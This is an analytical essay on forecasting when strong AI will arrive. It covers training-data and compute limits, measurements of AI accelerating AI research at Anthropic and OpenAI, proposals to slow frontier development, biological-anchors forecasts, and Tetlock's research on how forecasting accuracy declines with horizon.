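A training run with four times the compute needs twice as much text, and one with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times as much. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens of text.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times, which is partly why it is so much higher than LeCun's 20 to 30 trillion. The formula gives 300 trillion tokens for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, it reaches that amount in about 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around then.

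Developers can partly get around this by having models produce their own training data. Each new model trains on its predecessor's correct solutions, so it can solve harder problems and produce more advanced data. This helps much less in fields like management and teaching, where a program cannot check the answers.

Reinforcement learning has also improved AI quickly without much larger training runs. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025. They attribute gains like this largely to better training methods and expect developers to discover more such methods.

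*Slowdown After 2028* is more doubtful, citing signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already acquired from text. If so, the benefits of reasoning training would run out soon after the text does. This concern looks weaker since the mathematical results of 2026, when a model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture with a proof that was not in its training text. The concern could still apply to work that nobody can check automatically.

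The capability measurements so far show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that three had sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no change. These results are compatible with the AI100 panel's expectation that progress will come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning instead of scale. According to Smith, the panel also wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

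### By about 2030 or much later

People often argue from these limits that strong AI will arrive either by about 2030 or probably much later. Effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, has been growing about twelvefold a year. If every tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that produces strong AI, then strong AI is most likely to arrive in the years when effective compute grows fastest.

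Suppose that the chance is 10% a year at the present growth rate. The probability that strong AI arrives within five years is then

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Now suppose that after 2031, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow only 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 2.25-fold a year, about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale, and the yearly chance falls to about 3%. The next ten years together add only

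0.59 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰) = 15.5 percentage points

| By the end of | Yearly chance falls to 3% after 2031 | Yearly chance stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 41% | 41% |
| 2036 | 49% | 65% |
| 2041 | 56% | 79% |

The 10% is invented, but the table shows how an argument about chips and money can change a forecast. In the first case, the median arrival year is 2037, yet strong AI is at least three times as likely to arrive in any given year up to 2031 as in any later year.

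*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a similar change. It estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase that recently took six years would take 20 to 25. Compute would then grow roughly 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, close to the rate that better chips alone would provide.

Research staff cannot keep growing as quickly as they have either. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and at that rate it would have about 300,000 in 2033.

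The "by about 2030" half of the argument is better supported than the other half. The calculation assumes that strong AI depends mainly on reaching some level of effective compute. If it needs a new idea instead, such as a good method for continual learning, the yearly chance depends on how many people and machines are looking for it. In 2035 there would be far more chips and researchers than there are now, even if their numbers had stopped growing by then. The yearly chance might then stay near 10%, as in the last column, or rise.

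### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

AI could keep progress going after human staff and spending stop multiplying. Three sets of measurements from autumn 2026 show how much AI already contributes to that progress.

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff could see test scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and surveys of how much employees thought AI sped up their work. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also interviewed about 15 people. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

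Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The models mostly help researchers and have made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

This result should be treated with caution because the index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later rate look better. METR adds that the index has sometimes understated the growth in practical impact, so the error could go either way. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown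 Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The result is still important because it surprised people who had been studying the question. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

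OpenAI looked at how often its agents finish delegated research tasks unaided. The rise from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks hides large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
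| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The rates come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the twelvefold gain in personal productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence.

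People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers working on post-training and safety for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited every main idea to a person. For the newer model, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

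OpenAI's overall progress has sped up much less than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. The comparison periods differ from METR's, and the earlier one already includes reasoning models, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it appears. Even so, Anthropic's doubling may not hold for the whole industry.

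*TasteVal*, the test of how well AI chooses experiments, has eight research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a second model writes the code and reports the result, and the first model decides what to try next. The second model is the same in every run, which separates the tested model's judgement from its programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

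Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the test, recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions as the model. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

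The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of the recent acceleration seen in efficiency. So AI has become much quicker at matching a good expert's results, but its lead in the final result is growing more slowly. The test also uses problems with quick, clear feedback, and the model doesn't have to decide which problems are worth studying. OpenAI's researchers still think they make that decision better than their agents do, although one had no confidence that this would last.

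### Why faster researchers may still wait for chips

Experiments take time to run, so a researcher who works ten times as fast does not make AI progress ten times as fast. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast researchers could only triple its speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its researchers had more compute as well as better agents.

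Economists often describe such a situation with the formula

progress = labourᵃ × compute¹⁻ᵃ

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much depends on labour. The value of a follows from how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight. Anthropic has written that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Redwood reads as about 40 times.

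| Speed-up of labour needed to double progress | a | Progress with labour 12 times as fast | Progress with labour 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.43 | 2.9 times | 7.3 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 2.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make overall progress 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast as before, which is close to what METR found. The match may be a coincidence, since the polls are so unreliable. But the calculation shows that individual researchers can make enormous gains while overall progress only doubles.

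The formula treats compute as fixed, but better researchers can get more out of the same chips. They can run smaller experiments, write more efficient code and stop failing runs earlier. Doubling the multiplier that *TasteVal* measures has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chips used for experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* concludes that no single bottleneck is decisive and that dramatically faster progress is a real possibility despite all of them. METR saw no significant evidence that compute, data or algorithms would block further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

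How much AI can speed up its own progress depends a lot on when it can do most AI research. If that happens by 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, the supply of chips will still be growing rapidly. If it takes until 2033, the supply may be growing only 1.4-fold a year, and faster research would have to make up for the slower growth in compute before it could speed up overall progress.

### Slowing down on purpose

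AI companies might also choose to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei urged them to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disagreed.

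In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Such waits could add up. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each much stronger model, then waits three months. Each cycle takes nine months, so five years bring only three years and four months of progress. With the invented chance of 10% a year, the probability of strong AI by the end of 2031 falls from 41% to 30%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

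A complete one-year pause would reduce the probability from 41% to 34%. If a forecaster thought there was a one-in-four chance of such a pause, the overall forecast would fall only to 39%. A short pause matters most to someone who expects strong AI in 2031, because it would delay its arrival past the end of the forecast period. Someone who expects strong AI in 2028 would still expect it well before the end of 2031.

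The delay could also be shorter than the pause. Companies would probably keep installing chips they had already ordered, so progress could be unusually fast afterwards. But a pause that frightened investors could reduce the supply of chips for years. An agreement among American companies alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different way to slow progress on 30 November, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

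Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at its work without making it better at predicting text. Even with a better measure, limits on exceeding human ability would mainly delay superintelligence and might do little to delay strong AI, which only has to match people.

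OpenAI has already slowed some of its work without any agreement. After a security incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused part of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security. In September it announced that it had still met its goal of an automated research intern on time.

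## Why forecasts beyond about five years are thought unreliable

Many researchers treat 2030 or 2031 as roughly the last date worth forecasting in detail. Small errors in an estimated growth rate compound into large ones over a decade, companies' plans don't extend that far, and later progress may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Forecasters also have no earlier arrivals of strong AI to learn from, and their published forecasts can change what happens. These are good reasons to trust longer forecasts less, but none of them makes forecasting impossible after a particular year.

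### Small errors in a growth rate

METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every seven months, while the results since 2024 fit a doubling every four. Suppose two forecasters start from the same measurement and use one rate each. After t months, their projections differ by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

The table applies both rates to the 3.1-hour horizon (at 80% success) that METR measured in May 2026, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

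| Years ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 |
| 5 | 51 working years | 7 working months | 86 |
| 10 | 1.7 million working years | 224 working years | About 7,400 |

The ten-year figures are almost meaningless, since nobody knows what it would mean for an AI to finish a single task that takes a person 224 years. Even the slower trend is by then outside the range where the measure makes sense.

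Despite the 86-fold difference between them, both trends reach month-long tasks at 80% success well before the end of 2031. Whether AI reaches them by then depends on the choice of trend only at a stricter standard, such as 99%.

Errors in dates also grow more slowly than errors in levels. If a target is n doublings away, the two forecasters expect it in 4n and 7n months, so their dates differ by 3n months. That difference is a year and a half for a target 6 doublings away and five years for one 20 doublings away.

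### How past technologies behaved

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow and checked the answer against history. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock, with a standard deviation of K. The shocks add up, so after a bad year a technology's cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

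A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. The average squared error, in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from getting the trend wrong, as at least one of the two forecasters above must have done. It becomes the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the past record. The fraction at the front accounts for the fact that K must also be estimated.

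Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula fit well once they allowed for good and bad years to come in runs. The errors grew smoothly up to 20 years, with no jump at five years.

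Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. The next table shows the errors that the simple formula gives for their estimates of K, when forecasts are based on 12 yearly changes. An error of 2 means that the actual cost is typically about twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Solar modules | Transistors | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
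| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 51 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 810 |

How far ahead people can usefully forecast depends heavily on the technology. A ten-year forecast for solar modules is about as good as a five-year forecast for transistors, and much better than a one-year forecast for DNA sequencing. AI is probably closer to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year.

Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and a falling cost doesn't show when a technology will be able to do something new, so the comparison with AI is loose. They also chose technologies already known to have improved, which probably makes the past look more predictable than it was.

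More information about an industry doesn't necessarily improve forecasts much. Wright's law predicts costs from the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it was only slightly more accurate than predicting costs from the date, and that when one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

The formula suggests, as a rule of thumb, being wary of forecasts that reach further ahead than the record goes back. METR's record starts in 2019, so that would allow forecasts of about seven years. But if progress since 2024 follows a new, faster trend, the useful record is less than three years long.

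### How far ahead companies' plans reach

A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts produced. Most of the factories that will supply chips in 2030 must therefore already exist or be in preparation, while companies may not have chosen sites for those that will supply chips in 2036. Like Epoch AI, the report concludes that the inputs to AI development can keep growing exponentially until around 2030, but it adds that AI's path after that is "even harder to forecast".

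Construction plans are little help in predicting how fast algorithms will improve, however. The usual estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year is uncertain, and according to the report the evidence is consistent with anything from two to six times. Over five years, a twofold annual gain compounds to 32 times and a sixfold gain to 7,776 times, which is 243 times as much. So even a perfect list of the data centres planned for 2031 would leave effective compute very uncertain.

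Plans can also change, and according to the report, future investment is a major source of uncertainty even before 2030. The inputs become gradually harder to predict further ahead because they depend on commitments of different lengths: a data centre may take a year to build, a chip factory may take five, and a lease can last 30.

### Discoveries that nobody can date

If strong AI needs a new idea, no trend in chips will show when someone will have it. The philosopher Karl Popper made a general argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which he aimed at Marxism and other theories that claim to know where history is going:

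1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. A physicist who wrote down general relativity in 1900 would have discovered it 15 years before Einstein. Similarly, anyone who could describe exactly how a machine will learn a job from experience could start building that machine now.

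But people can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for some five decades. Engineers planned around this pace, although they couldn't have described in advance most of the inventions that sustained it. Popper would call this a trend rather than a law. A trend may stop at any time, but it can still support a probabilistic forecast.

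Popper's argument applies to short forecasts as well as long ones. Longer forecasts are less reliable only because they leave more time for surprises. If a discovery takes ten years on average and is equally likely at any moment, the chance that someone makes it is about 10% within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. There is a 50% chance that it comes between about 3 and 14 years from now. A forecaster can give these probabilities but has no basis for naming a particular year.

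The argument is also irrelevant if existing methods are enough. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looks back at AI forecasts made around 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had expected a change of method to overturn calculations based on computing power, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920. According to the essay, this had not happened by 2026, and most progress had come from more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency. Reasoning models visibly bent the trend around 2024, but the essay doesn't count them as a change on that scale.

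### No past cases to learn from

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. If it rains on only half the days for which they gave a 70% chance, they can correct their method. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters cannot do this, because AGI would arrive only once and hasn't arrived yet. Philip Tetlock measured how well experts foresee political and economic events, but nobody can test forecasts of AGI's arrival the same way.

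Even at the end of 2031, whether strong AI has arrived can't by itself show which forecasters have the better method. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of strong AI by then and another gives 60%. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours the lower forecast by only two to one, because the forecasters gave that outcome 80% and 40%. If it does arrive, the result favours the higher forecast by three to one.

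Forecasters learn more slowly from longer forecasts. Over a 40-year career, a forecaster can make and check eight successive five-year forecasts, but only two 20-year forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, to identify the best forecasters and methods sooner. They also warn that someone who does well on precise, short-term questions may do badly on vague, long-term ones.

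An assessment for RAND, which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, rates the robustness of the signals people use to judge when AGI will come. It gives high ratings to growth in compute, capital investment and the general shift toward earlier forecasts, but a low rating to forecasts of a particular year. I would be more cautious about the shift toward earlier forecasts.

Forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models, so surveys, prediction markets and calculations can shift together without providing independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks and incentives can cause correlated errors.

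### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect AI development, unlike an astronomer's prediction, which has no effect on the planet. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. A forecast that strong AI is close may attract investors and researchers who speed up development, but it may also alarm governments into slowing it.

Moore's law is an example of a forecast that became more reliable because people believed it. Gordon Moore described it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew that if they fell behind the curve, a competitor who kept to it would overtake them, and the industry used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps.

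A forecast can influence the events it predicts, and a longer forecast leaves more time for this to happen. Companies have already ordered most of the chips they will install next year, so a forecast published today can do little to change what happens in 2027. It could have a much larger effect on events in 2032, because investors, voters and governments will have had years to respond. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast.

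### Where the five-year limit comes from

No institution seems to have set five years as the limit, and the figure doesn't come from a calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest, because it looks in detail only as far as 2030, just under five years after it came out in February. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's description of AI's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain". Epoch AI's main studies of chips and electricity also stop at 2030, no doubt partly because it is a round number.

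The report uses four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that lack a robust ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
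| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer and learn on the job to some extent | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and learn easily during use | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Only the last scenario would count as strong AI. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider all four plausible in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, but give none of them a probability. The experts they consulted had low confidence in their ability to predict progress "by 2030 and beyond". Even within five years, then, the plausible outcomes already range from a standstill to machines that outperform people.

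The scenarios rest on evidence up to October 2025, and part of their range is already out of date. The Safety Report expected AI to complete hours-long software projects with an 80% success rate by 2027 or 2028, but METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026. Experts it cites gave even odds that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Progress may still stall, but only above the level of 2025. These forecasts failed within months, so some forecasts shorter than five years are unreliable too.

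### What a refusal to forecast assumes

People who decline to forecast still have to make decisions that depend on the future. A student who starts ten years of medical training assumes hospitals will need doctors in the late 2030s, and a company that signs a 30-year lease on a data centre assumes it will still want it in 2056. If neither thinks about AI, both are in effect forecasting that it will make little difference.

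A simple calculation shows what such a decision implies. Suppose that preparing for strong AI by 2040 costs C and would prevent a loss of L if it came. If p is the probability that it comes by then, preparation is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If the loss is 20 times the cost of preparing, a government that chooses not to prepare is acting as if the probability were below 5%. It may have other reasons, such as doubting that preparation would work. But "nobody can know" isn't a reason to treat the probability as close to zero.

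*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the mistake of concluding that, because a forecast might be wrong, people can carry on as if everything will stay normal. A forecast can be wrong in either direction, so strong AI might also come sooner than expected.

This reply doesn't justify naming a specific year for strong AI. Farmer and Lafond warn that single-number forecasts can be dangerous if taken too seriously, and recommend giving a full probability distribution. For example, they forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year after 2013, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. The range of possible prices is wide, but an energy planner can still use the forecast.

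### Biological anchors

The best-known long-range forecast of this kind is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology. One anchor is the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme is all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³.
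2. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seems.
3. Project how fast effective compute will grow, and work out when developers could afford each amount.

*Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the same blog, gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a very wide range, with medians of 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones, and chances by 2036 from 45% down to 2%.

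An ordinary growth rate turned out to matter more than the strange-looking anchors. Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. Cotra had acknowledged that she had studied this part of the model least, and she based it mainly on one paper about image recognition.

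Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the one at issue, takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would move it to 2033. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model in 2025, the forecast date for AGI was 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised Cotra's model for treating such rates as fixed numbers. Giving each rate a range would have widened the forecast and made early dates more likely.

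Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, agreed with most of the criticisms. The method treats compute as the only major obstacle and assumes a crude form of trial and error that developers probably won't use. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends it as a way to rule out extreme views:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
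|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky's lower bound for 2036 has held up well, because few forecasters would now give less than 10%. His upper bound looks much weaker. Kokotajlo and Patel both expect AI at least as good as the best human experts by 2030, although the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is still well inside Karnofsky's range. Bounds are safer than a single date, but they depend on the same growth rates, so they can be wrong for the same reason.

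### Scenarios and triggers

RAND advises using long-range forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for both early and late arrivals of AGI in the same way, starting with measures that are useful in either case, such as having government staff who can test AI systems.

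Other measures can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or largely automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, since the meaning of a threshold is often unclear until AI reaches it. AI has already passed professional exams and tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy much.

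Triggers must also leave enough time to act. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. If task length doubles every four months, AI would go from two-week projects to month-long ones in about four months, far less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. A government that wants two years' warning of month-long projects would need a trigger six doublings earlier, at tasks of about 2.6 hours. AI had already passed that level at 80% success by May 2026. If task length instead doubles every seven months, the trigger would be at about 15 hours, and the government might still have time to set it.

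## How forecasters' accuracy falls as they look further ahead

How quickly forecasters' accuracy falls depends heavily on the subject. In a study that followed forecasts for 25 years, specialists stayed good at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, while specialists in border disputes did no better than other educated people. The common claim that experts do no better than chance when predicting events five years ahead comes from research on politics and economics that had very little data beyond five years, and it greatly overstates the drop in accuracy.

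### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) counts about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Each expert answered questions about two countries in their own field and two outside it.

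Tetlock scored the answers in two ways. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often such events happened. If events that an expert called 80% likely happened 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. Discrimination measures how well the expert separated events that happened from events that did not, so a high score is good. The two combine into the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

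Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, gives separate results for short-range forecasts, which look one to two years ahead, and long-range ones. The long-range forecasts usually look three to five years ahead, but they include a few longer ones whose outcomes were known by 2005.

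| Forecasts | Calibration error, short | Calibration error, long | Discrimination, short | Discrimination, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the expert's own field | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Outside it | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

In their own field, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Outside their field, their calibration improved slightly at long range.

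Tetlock compared the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each of the three outcomes the same probability. The experts' total error was roughly 2% lower than the chimp's at short range and 2% higher at long range. The chimp is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, but its discrimination is zero. Its total error therefore equals the uncertainty, which is about 0.22 with three outcomes. For the experts, calibration error minus discrimination changes that total by −0.004 at short range and +0.005 at long range.

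The experts did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock calls this overconfidence the book's major finding. An overconfident expert could beat the chimp by moving every probability some way toward one third. A poor score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the events were unpredictable.

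The chimp, meaning random guessing, is also a strange standard for judging experts. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only sensible answers. This helps a random guesser, who can't pick an absurd answer such as economic growth of a million per cent. Collins prefers to compare the experts with simple rules that assume recent trends will continue. These rules beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin.

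Some experts who scored badly replied that the questions covered too short a period to show the great trends they believed in. But these experts held opposing ideologies and expected opposing trends, so at most a few of them could have been right in the long run.

### Where the five-year claim comes from

In September 2012 Tetlock and the political scientist Mike Horowitz wrote in *Foreign Policy* about the long-range reports of US intelligence agencies. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes their statement that, at five years, most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock repeated the point and added that those who do better than the chimp still don't beat simple extrapolation. In *Superforecasting*, published the same year, he wrote that the accuracy of experts in the earlier project had "declined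 toward chance five years out".

All of this rests on the comparison in the table above. Accuracy did move toward chance as forecasts looked further ahead, but Muehlhauser found the differences smaller than the claim had led him to expect. The experts were also close to chance at one or two years, so the figures don't show that five years was the point where they lost their ability to predict events. The book had only a few ten-year results and no 25-year ones.

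Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, write that Tetlock's earlier project did not show forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years, and that it had no data bearing directly on the question. They also complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. British politicians used the book to dismiss experts' warnings about Brexit, which Tetlock calls "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

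### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, gives more detail over a much shorter range. He ran it with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, and it won a tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Each year the project gave the most accurate 2% the title "superforecasters". According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

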